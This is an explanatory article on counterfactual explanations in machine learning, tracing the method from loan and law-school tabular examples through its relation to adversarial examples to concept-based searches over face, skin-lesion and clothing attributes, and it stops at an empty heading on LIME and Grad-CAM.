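# Concept-based counterfactual explanations for images and text

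## Counterfactual explanations for tabular data

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The example uses tabular data, in which each row is a case (here an applicant) and each column is a named quantity such as income or age. Concept-based counterfactual explanations extend the idea to images and text by expressing the change in terms of concepts, which are properties people can name and recognise in an input, such as stripes in a photograph or poor service in a restaurant review. The tabular version is simpler, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

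A counterfactual explanation is one way to give a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this outcome rather than that one?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people rarely want every cause of an event. They mostly ask because they expected something else, and they want to know what made the difference. The contrast also shortens the answer. To explain why a classifier labelled an arthropod a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention its six legs and leave out its eyes and wings. Miller calls the outcome that did not happen the "foil". In the loan example, the foil is approval, and the counterfactual is the higher income that would have led to it.

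Wachter and colleagues wrote with European data protection law in mind. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing a description of the inside of a model that may contain millions of variables. They thought the law at that point gave people no binding right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court has since found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the same law. A complex formula would not satisfy that right, but a national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

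### Searching for the smallest change

The search starts from a trained model f and the row x that describes the person. The researcher picks a target output y′ and looks for a new row x′ that solves this problem:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the real row x and the new row x′. The term (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between the model's output for the new row and the target y′, and λ is the weight on that gap. Minimising over x′ searches for the row that makes the total smallest. Maximising over λ makes the target a requirement, because if any gap remains, increasing λ raises the total without limit. The solution is therefore the closest row that hits the target.

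In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ with one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the data and holds the model's weights fixed, so any optimiser that can train the model seems to work here too. The search can settle on a local optimum, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

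Later papers identified two weaknesses in this set-up. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, Russell (2019), a co-author of the original method, pointed out that hitting the target precisely requires a very large λ, which turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley that optimisers handle badly. Russell returned to an explicit constraint on the output and solved the problem with integer programming, but this approach covers only linear models. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) objected to using the squared gap for yes/no decisions. If a model approves every applicant whose score exceeds 0.5, aiming for a score of exactly 1 moves the row much further than necessary. Their replacement stops penalising the row once its score is safely past the threshold.

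The choice of distance matters more than the choice of optimiser. Wachter and colleagues suggest the following as a sensible default:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of column k, which is the median distance between the column's values and their median. Dividing each change by MADₖ puts the columns on a common scale, so a given change adds more to the distance in a column where people barely differ than in one where they differ widely. MADₖ is used instead of the standard deviation because a few extreme rows hardly affect a median. Adding up absolute changes (the L1 distance) also tends to leave most columns unchanged, whereas squaring the changes favours small adjustments to all of them.

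### A law-school example

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on records of American law students. They trained a neural network to predict a student's first-year grades from three columns: grade average before law school, score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), and race, coded as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". Even this small network has 941 weights. For each student, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict a score of 0, which represents the average student.

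Person 3 in the paper has a predicted score of −0.77. The answer depends heavily on the distance:

| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 3's real data | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared distance, race free to take any value | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared distance, race held to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| L1 distance weighted by MAD, race held to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless because race is coded as 0 or 1. Running the search twice, once with race fixed at each value, and keeping the closer answer avoided this problem, but the results then included an impossible grade average of 5.3. Grade averages in this dataset run from 1.5 to 4.0, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021).

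The impossible grade arises because plain squared distance ignores units. It treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large changes, although exam scores vary over a much wider range. The squared distance from Person 3 is 2.0² + 0.9² + 1² = 5.81 for the row with the grade of 5.3 and 5.5² + 1² = 31.25, more than five times as large, for the row with the exam score of 33.5.

Dividing by the MAD reverses the order. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) gives medians and quartiles for the law-school data: the middle half of students scored between 33 and 41 on the exam, with a median of 37, and had grade averages between 3.0 and 3.5, with a median of 3.2. Those figures imply a MAD of about 4 for the exam and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the grade average. Taking 0.25 for the latter, the row with the impossible grade now costs 2.0/0.25 + 0.9/4, or about 8.2, while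 the other row costs 5.5/4, or about 1.4. (Both rows change race, so that cost cancels out of the comparison.)

The distance formula must be modified for columns like race. It divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which Russell noted is always zero for a two-valued column because at least half the rows share the median value. Russell substituted a rescaled standard deviation. Mothilal and colleagues use a simpler rule for categorical columns, in which a column adds 1 to the distance if its value changes and 0 otherwise.

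The final counterfactual for Person 3 is that the network would have predicted an average score if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This shows that the model depends on race, because changing race adds to the distance and the search would have left it unchanged if the change had not helped to reach the target. The other black student in the paper's sample got the same kind of answer, with an exam score of 35.8 and race "white". The three white students got answers that mention only the exam, but race may still have affected their predictions. Wachter and colleagues explain that a counterfactual includes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so a column's absence does not show that it had no effect. They also recommend large-scale statistics over individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

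### Judging a counterfactual

Four properties come up throughout the literature, and the rows for Person 3 show that a counterfactual can have some of them without the others.

A counterfactual is valid if the proposed change alters the model's output as intended. Here, the network must return 0, or close to it, for the new row. The row with a grade average of 5.3 meets this condition. A network computes an output for any numbers, so validity does not rule out nonsensical rows.

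Proximity means that the changed input stays close to the original under a stated distance. The choice of distance matters because, as the arithmetic above shows, two distances that both seem reasonable can rank the same two rows in opposite orders. Researchers have not agreed on which to use. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) uses the L1 distance, while Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, use the straight-line distance. Sparsity means that only a few features change, and it is easier to define, since both papers count the changed columns. The weighted L1 answer changes two of Person 3's three columns, and the squared-distance answer changes all three.

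Plausibility means that the changed input looks like one that could occur in reality. The grade of 5.3 is implausible, while an exam score of 33.5 and a grade average of 3.3 both fall within the middle half of students. Checking each column separately is not always enough, because a combination of ordinary values can be unlike anything in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates this problem with a short path across the decision boundary that leaves the region where real data lie. Wachter and colleagues raised a similar worry about images. Ahmed and colleagues measure plausibility as the average distance from the new row to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

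*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes whether a counterfactual is plausible, meaning the resulting row is realistic, from whether it is actionable, meaning the person can do what it takes to get there. Person 3's counterfactual is plausible, because a white student could have an exam score of 33.5, but it is not actionable, because Person 3 cannot become that student. This makes it poor advice to the student, though it is still good evidence about the model.

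The 2017 method still serves as a baseline, and Ahmed and colleagues included it in a benchmark of 27 methods. They tested it on up to 50 people per dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction. With a linear model, it found a valid counterfactual every time on both COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, and a dataset of borrowers. With a small neural network, the success rate fell to 74% on COMPAS and 70% on the borrower dataset. This drop fits the worry about local solutions, since the objective has only one minimum with a linear model but can have many with a neural network. They ran the methods with default settings, so tuning might close part of the gap. The method changed an average of one column on COMPAS, but nearly eight of 20 on the borrower dataset.

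### Changing one column while the others stay fixed

The method assumes that one column can change while the others stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues include this assumption in their definition and concede that it is naive. They defend it partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and that it is reasonable to treat a mistake in one column as independent of mistakes in the rest. They add that an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay reader.

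The defence is weaker when somebody uses the explanation as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Changing one column at a time gives two counterfactuals, a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also increases the balance by $3,000 to $28,000, which brings the total to exactly $225,000. The applicant therefore needs a rise of $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the first counterfactual.

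The error can also run the other way. Karimi and colleagues give the case of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude for a better yield. The air is colder there, temperature also affects the yield, and the prediction may not improve at all. The counterfactual remains true of the model in both examples, since the model would give the stated output for the stated row. The trouble is that acting on one column produces a different row. (Concepts in a text can depend on each other in the same way.)

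### From a row of numbers to a sentence

Once the search has found x′, a simple program can turn it into a sentence by comparing it with the original row and printing the name and new value of each column that changed. Wachter and colleagues did this for a second network, which predicted the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight columns. One woman's explanation was that her risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. Even if she doesn't know whether that level is high, she can ask a doctor about it.

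A counterfactual explanation for tabular data is only as clear as the columns it refers to. Russell describes a credit dataset with a column for the number of months since a borrower's most recent delinquency. The column also contains special codes, including −7 for "condition not met" and −8 for the absence of usable records. A change from 7 to 8 means one more month, but a change from −7 to −8 isn't a change in quantity, so a search that treats the codes as numbers will produce explanations that make no sense. Income and exam scores avoid this problem because someone chose what to measure, and in what unit, before any model was trained on the data. An applicant can therefore understand "£15,000 more income", and a student can understand "5.5 more points on the exam".

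## Why the same search fails on images and text

A photograph is also a row of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 columns. The search for the smallest change works on such a row without modification, and Wachter and colleagues point out that standard techniques solve it efficiently even for very large networks. But the result is usually useless as an explanation, because the changed image looks exactly like the original.

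### Adversarial examples

Researchers were producing such images before anyone proposed them as explanations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for changes to an image that increase a network's prediction error, and found hardly perceptible ones that made the network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it.

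Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, wrote down one problem that covers both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations:

min over x′: d(x, x′)  subject to  f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x)

The symbols mean the same as in the tabular search, except that the outputs are now classes. The two problems have the same form, although Szegedy and colleagues used the straight-line distance and Wachter and colleagues used a weighted sum of absolute changes. Wachter and colleagues discuss DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

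Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by the same small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

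ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Digital images often store each colour value in 256 steps, so the smallest possible shift is 1/255 of the full range, which nobody can see. With 150,528 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of "cat", that is enough to take the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%.

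With three inputs and the same weights, the score moves by only 0.0001. To move it by 5.9, each input would have to change by nearly 200 times its full range. (A real model with three columns would have larger weights, but any change would still be limited to three numbers that a person can read.) The direction of the shifts also matters. If all the weights have a size of exactly 0.01 and each of the 150,528 inputs moves up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Ordinary camera noise therefore does little harm, while a search for the nearest input with another label finds shifts whose effects on the score add up.

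Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction worst for the classifier, and the error rate rose to 99%. A shift of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. They also found that the pattern of shifts, which is all a counterfactual explanation could show here, does not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

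The arithmetic is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the opposite. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions of the network, more than a path in a random direction did. The cause remains disputed, but Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, still describe standard gradient-based methods for image counterfactuals as prone to producing adversarial examples.

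### What separates an explanation from an attack

The same search gives a loan applicant a sentence about income but gives the owner of an image classifier a picture that doesn't explain the decision. Browne and Swift call this gap the "explanatory divide".

Wachter and colleagues offered two reasons for the gap. They thought the standard attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many pixels over a few changes that a person could understand. They also suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images" and so do not describe a possible world. They concluded that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers found better ways to characterise natural images.

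Browne and Swift reply to the point about distance with an attack that changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) started with 400 candidate changes, each specifying a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. For up to 100 rounds, they combined candidates into new ones and kept those that best served the attack. They needed only the network's output probabilities. A one-pixel change is the sparsest possible change to an image, and a viewer can see where it is, but it doesn't explain why the network mistook a picture of one thing for another.

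Browne and Swift's claim that one pixel is enough to flip the label "in the majority of cases" holds for only some of the experiments. Su and colleagues succeeded on 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network, in a version of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs with added distortions. The rate was 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 16% on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The argument still holds at these lower rates, because it requires only that some sparse changes flip the label without explaining it.

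Browne and Swift concede that such precisely arranged noise is unlikely to arise by chance. But they see no reason to exclude manipulated images from possible worlds, since people encounter so many of them in this one. They also cite experiments in which adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed.

Their own explanation is that the inputs lack meaning. People already use income, grade average and body mass index when they think about loans, grades and health, but no one uses the redness of one pixel to decide whether a picture shows a building. The properties they do use, such as windows or a roof, correspond to scattered combinations of pixel values, and neither a sparse nor a spread-out change to the pixels will isolate one. The mathematics is the same for pixel values and meaningful features, so on this view no improvement to the search or the distance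 measure can solve the problem.

Browne and Swift then imagine a good explanation, in which hidden neuron 41435 generally activates for hubcaps. The network labelled an image "building" when this neuron's activation was 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This counterfactual explanation has the same structure as the loan example, except that the quantity comes from inside the network. They admit that the example is contrived. Researchers had found one neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but they had also found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others that had no discernible meaning.

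Adversarial changes can sometimes carry meaning that people recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed from several networks can reveal recognisable shapes, including that of a frog. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites work in which networks trained on adversarial examples yield changes that people find easier to understand. Neither finding makes the original search a good way to explain a particular network's decision, because an average over several networks does not explain the decision of any one of them, and retraining a network produces a different model from the one whose decision needed explaining.

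Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by misclassification, which only adversarial examples require. In his example of a perfect image classifier, a search that starts from a picture of a 3 could still return the nearest picture that the classifier labels 9, and that picture would really show a 9. It would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier has made no mistake. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, because otherwise it may include changes that had no effect on the decision, while an attacker needs only an input that is close enough.

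This also gives Freiesleben a reply to Browne and Swift, since an attack can use meaningful inputs. In one of his examples, a loan applicant gets approval by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Everyone understands the column "number of pets", and the bank probably won't check it. Conversely, he cites methods that seem to produce meaningful counterfactual images without using any higher-level concepts from the network.

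Freiesleben explains why the search on images tends to end at an image that the model misclassifies. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest point with a different label is therefore likely to be an image unlike those the model was trained on, where its output is unreliable, even though the image often looks realistic to a person. Freiesleben doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem, though he leaves the question open. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any measure that matches human judgment should also count them as close. He suspects that part of the problem is that the models have not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart.

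Freiesleben's criterion, misclassification, is clear, but it requires someone to know the true label, and not everyone has adopted it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the size of the change instead and reuses slightly altered counterfactuals as adversarial examples during training. Freiesleben's criterion also does not solve the problem of explanation. An adversarial image is valid, close to the original and looks like a real photograph, and it can be sparse. Its pixel values would indeed have changed the model's output. But a person cannot put the difference between the two images into words, and Browne and Swift's diagnosis is more useful on that point.

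Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method return the same answer. They assumed that the model's score is approximately linear near the input, so that f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. With a suitable setting of λ, the method of Wachter and colleagues then changes the input by

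δ = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² × w

where s is the target score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying this change by the weights gives exactly s − f(x), the amount by which the score has to move. DeepFool's step is −f(x) / ‖w‖² × w. The two are identical when s is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. An attack by Carlini and Wagner also gives the same result for one setting of its parameters.

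Pawelczyk and colleagues compared counterfactual methods with adversarial attacks on tabular data, including COMPAS and a dataset for predicting income. They ranked the columns by how much each method changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Counterfactual methods and attacks that used the same type of search had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. When one method followed gradients and the other used a generative model, the correlation fell as low as 0.63. The type of search therefore mattered more than whether the method was designed to explain or to attack. All of these experiments used straight-line distance, so they do not show whether the methods agree as closely under the weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend.

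### Adding and removing without a neutral value

Some explanations depend on what is missing. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor settles on flu because the patient has no chills or sputum. Dhurandhar and colleagues call these absent symptoms pertinent negatives, meaning things absent from the input whose addition would change the prediction. A pertinent positive is a smallest part of the input that is enough on its own for the same prediction.

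The contrastive explanations method finds pertinent positives and pertinent negatives for a neural network's classification. In a demonstration on white handwritten digits on a black background, the pertinent positive for one image of a 3 is a set of white pixels that looks like a 3 by itself. The pertinent negative is a small horizontal line at the top that, if added, would make the network classify the digit as a 5. The explanation is that the network classified the image as a 3 because those pixels are present and the line is absent.

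To find the pertinent negative, the method starts from the image x₀ and looks for an addition δ that solves

min over δ: c · L(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

L(x₀ + δ) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. Minimising it pushes the image into another class, but once that class leads by a chosen margin, a larger lead no longer lowers the objective. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds digits well but strange images badly, so a large gap between an image and its rebuilt version suggests that the image is implausible. The weights c, β and γ balance the terms.

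For the pertinent positive, δ may contain only material already in the image. The method feeds δ alone to the network and reverses the loss so that the original class must score highest. Dhurandhar and colleagues regard these restrictions as the main difference from an adversarial attack, which can both add and delete. The original image plus its pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual reached only by adding material.

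In tests of the method, every pertinent negative changed the prediction and every pertinent positive preserved it. The autoencoder also made the marks easier to interpret. For example, the line that turned a 4 into a 9 became much more pronounced. Experts reviewed 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud, and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Two older methods that highlight relevant features scored 88.2% and 86.6% on the positives, a difference of only one or two invoices. Invoices suit the method well because their features are events that either happened or didn't, such as a vendor having an address in a tax haven.

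In the digit images, black also serves as a neutral value. A pixel value of 0 means no ink, and any higher value means some ink. A colour photograph has no such neutral value. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the median or most common pixel value as "no signal" and treating any move away from it as an addition. But if a brown dog fills most of a photograph, the most common value may be the dog's colour, which would then count as "no signal".

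Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), several of whom also worked on the original method, explain in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* why raising the colour values does not work either. If a dark bird is set against a white sky, raising its pixels towards white makes the bird disappear, although the rule for digits counts this as adding something. The same problem can occur within a single pixel. If its red, green and blue values are 200, 30 and 30, raising the green and blue to 200 turns it from red to light grey. They note that in greyscale images too, the added part may mean nothing to a viewer even when the whole image looks realistic. They redefined addition in terms of attributes such as glasses or a smile.

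Deleting part of a photograph raises the same difficulty. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) divides an image into segments and looks for a set whose removal changes the class, where every segment in the set is needed for the change. Segments are easier to recognise than pixels, but something has to fill the space they leave, and a black or blurred patch may itself affect the prediction.

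### Words have meanings, but edits are difficult

Text seems to avoid these problems, since a word means something to a reader and deleting it leaves no coloured patch behind. One of the earliest counterfactual methods relied on this. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) explained a document's classification by finding a minimal set of words whose removal would change the class. One application was to web pages that a classifier had flagged as adult content.

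The method is simple for a linear classifier, as *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes. It calculates each word's contribution to the score by multiplying the word's weight by its value in the document, then removes words, starting with the largest contribution, until the class changes. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review as a complaint if its score is above 0, and the review reads: "The waiter was rude, the soup was cold and we waited an hour, but the view was lovely." If "rude" contributes 1.2, "cold" 0.9, "waited" 0.5, "lovely" −0.6 and the other words nothing, the score is 2.0. Removing "rude" lowers it to 0.8, and removing "cold" as well lowers it to −0.1. The explanation is that the classifier would not have called the review a complaint without the words "rude" and "cold".

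This explanation is readable, and removing fewer words would not change the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes the method for other kinds of model as a heuristic best-first search, which keeps extending the most promising set of removed words.

But the edited review reads "the waiter was, the soup was and we waited an hour". The broken grammar makes no difference to a classifier that only counts words. A network that also uses word order, however, receives a sentence unlike those in its training data, and its output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing complaint. Wachter and colleagues noted another limit, that the method only removes words and does not easily extend to adding them. It therefore cannot find a pertinent negative, such as an apology whose absence led a classifier to label a letter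 as hostile.

Replacing words instead of deleting them can keep a sentence whole, but it makes the search harder. A pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, and a gradient shows which direction to take, but no series of small steps leads from "cold" to "warm" through other words. A search that adjusts the numbers a network uses to represent a word will usually stop at values that match no word. Trying the alternatives one by one soon becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 versions that differ in one word and about 170 billion that differ in two.

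Most of those versions are ungrammatical or absurd. A small edit can also greatly change a text's meaning, as *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes in comparing text with images. Inserting "not" reverses a claim, while a long paraphrase may change every word and leave the claim intact, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of proximity. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), it was so difficult to produce good counterfactual texts with neural networks that early studies paid or recruited people to write them. The editors had to change as little as possible while keeping the text fluent.

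Later methods automated much of this work. *CREST* (2023) describes one called MiCE, which blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, uses a language model to fill the gaps, and searches for the smallest edit that still changes the classifier's prediction. The language model helps keep the sentence fluent, but the explanation is still a list of word changes.

A list of words describes a property poorly when no single word expresses it. For example, "Would you mind sending me the file by noon, if it isn't too much trouble?" is more polite than "Send me the file by noon" because it combines a question form, a conditional clause and the phrase "would you mind". If a classifier routes polite messages to a different department, a word-level counterfactual might list "would", "mind" and "trouble" for this message and entirely different words for the next one. A reader would have to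 work out that both lists are about politeness.

### Searching over concepts

A concept is something people can name and recognise, such as politeness in a piece of text or stripes in a photograph. It can be as small as a hubcap or as broad as the lighting of a scene. Because people recognise concepts, they can understand a statement such as "the classifier would have called this animal a zebra if it had had stripes" without knowing which pixels would have to change.

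The common proposal for images and text is to search over concepts instead of raw inputs. The search replaces an image's 150,528 colour values with perhaps a few dozen numbers, each measuring how strongly one concept is present, and looks for the smallest change to those numbers that alters the model's output. Concepts then play the role that columns play in a table. Politeness, for example, becomes a single number even though many different words can express it. Adding or removing a feature also has a clear meaning again, because an animal can lack stripes, whereas a pixel always has some colour value, even if it is black or white.

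A model for tabular data computes its output directly from the columns. A standard image or text classifier takes in pixels or words, so someone has to work out after training how strongly each concept is present and how the output depends on it. The list of concepts may also leave out something that matters. If Freiesleben is right that networks have not learned the robust concepts people use, part of a classifier's output will depend on faint, unnamed patterns, which a search restricted to named concepts cannot find.

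## Adding attributes to a face or a skin lesion

Luss and colleagues developed a search method called CEM-MAF (contrastive explanations method using monotonic attribute functions), which finds pertinent positives and pertinent negatives for colour photographs. It redefines adding something to a photograph as raising the score of a named attribute without lowering the score of any other. They first posted the work in 2019, and the final version (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has a new title, *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, and reports larger experiments.

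### Attribute detectors and an image generator

An attribute function takes an image and returns a number that rises as an attribute, the concept in this method, becomes stronger. For faces, each function is a separate neural network trained on labelled photographs to detect one attribute, such as bangs or heavy makeup. These networks are not part of the classifier being explained, so their scores are estimates of what is in the picture and don't show how the classifier works inside.

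To change a face without filling it with noise, Luss and colleagues use a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. Their face generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This should exclude most of the invisible noise that a search over pixels finds.

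The original photograph needs a code as well. AIX360, an open-source toolkit that includes CEM-MAF, provides one for the sample image in its demonstration. To explain a photograph of their own, users first have to find a code from which the generator reproduces it.

### The search for a pertinent negative

Let x₀ be the original image, z₀ its code and D the generator, so that a new code z produces the new image x′ = D(z). If gᵢ is the detector for attribute i, the search solves

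min over z:  γ Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x′), 0) + β Σᵢ |gᵢ(x′)| + c · L(x′) + η‖x₀ − x′‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

The first term discourages removing attributes. If a detector's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the term grows by 0.6γ, and if the score rises, the term stays the same. The second term sums all the scores, so it grows with each added attribute and keeps additions few. L is the loss from the earlier method for digits, and κ is the margin by which the new class must lead. The last two terms keep the new image's pixels and code, respectively, close to the original's. Among the candidates that change the class, the method returns the one whose code is closest to z₀.

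The AIX360 demonstration starts from a photograph that the classifier labels as an old man who is not smiling. That class scores 4.7, and the next highest scores −3.1. After 250 search steps, "old man, smiling" scores 7.8, the original class scores −0.6, and the program prints "Added High_Cheekbones".

The new class leads by 8.4 in raw score, although the required margin was 5. A lead of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1 between the two classes. The search therefore went far beyond the point where the decision changes, so the counterfactual is valid but probably not the closest one. For the faces in the 2021 version, Luss and colleagues required a lead of only 0.02 in the model's confidence.

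### The search for a pertinent positive

The search for a pertinent positive divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels (about 200 in the published examples) and does not use the generator. It looks for a few patches that are enough for the classifier to return the original class when the rest of the image is masked, and it penalises masks that raise any attribute's score. The search gives each patch a weight between 0 and 1, then restores the patches one at a time in order of weight until the classifier returns the original class.

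For the man in the AIX360 demonstration, the first patch alone produced the label "young man, not smiling". The second changed it to "young man, smiling", and the third changed it back. The sixth patch produced "old man, not smiling", and the search stopped there.

### Faces

Luss and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They trained a classifier with eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. For the explanations they chose 11 other attributes: high cheekbones, narrow eyes, oval face, bags under the eyes, heavy makeup, lipstick, bangs, and grey, brown, black or blonde hair. They left out the attributes that define the classes because explaining a smile by saying that the person is smiling would be useless.

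In one photograph, the classifier labels the person a young smiling man. When the search adds a second hair colour (brown), makeup and bangs, the label changes to an old smiling woman. Luss and colleagues suggest that a single hair colour is associated with youth, and the lack of makeup or bangs with being male. This is plausible, but the example does not test it, because it combines all three additions and both age and sex change. Any of the additions could have caused either change. A user also cannot ask only why the classifier called the man young, because the objective accepts any other class.

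The explanation also depends on the search settings. Luss and colleagues penalised only the distance between the codes to get the old smiling woman. When they penalised the number of attributes instead, the search added a single attribute to the same photograph, and the new label was "young man, not smiling". Both explanations can be true of the classifier, but users shown different ones would form very different ideas of what mattered.

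### Skin lesions and clothes

The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, which come with diagnoses but no attribute labels. Luss and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can generate new images, to encode each image as 32 numbers. Their variant discourages correlations between the numbers, in the hope that each will capture one visible property. Varying one number from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed shows what it controls. They kept ten numbers that correspond to size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border is. The attribute function is the number itself, or its negative if the attribute increases as the number decreases.

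The classifier sorts skin lesions into seven diagnoses. It labelled one lesion as a melanoma (a skin cancer), but would have labelled it as a nevus (an ordinary mole) if the lesion had been rounder. It would have labelled another lesion, a benign keratosis, as a melanoma if the lesion had been darker. Luss and colleagues point out that melanomas really are asymmetrical, because cancer cells grow quickly and irregularly.

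The first explanation is believable because it agrees with medical knowledge, but changes other than roundness might work just as well. For lesions labelled "nevus", the pertinent positive was a single patch, which Luss and colleagues attribute to the dataset's heavy bias towards that class. If the classifier defaults to "nevus" whenever it has little evidence, many different changes to a melanoma might produce that label.

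What it means to add an attribute is also less clear for lesions than for faces. A face can have makeup or lack it, but the lesion explanations include opposites such as "lighter" and "darker", or "rounder" and "more oval". A round lesion contains nothing that an oval one lacks, so which direction counts as adding is a convention.

Luss and colleagues also compared CEM-MAF with their earlier method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. CEM-MAF turned a pair of trousers into a coat by adding sleeves and fabric between the legs, whereas the earlier method found no pertinent negative. CEM-MAF also turned a sneaker into an ankle boot by adding a heel and more fabric. The earlier method changed some of the sneaker's pixels and got the label "sandal", for no reason a viewer could see. These are only a few examples, but they directly show the benefit of searching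 over attributes instead of pixels.

### Comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM

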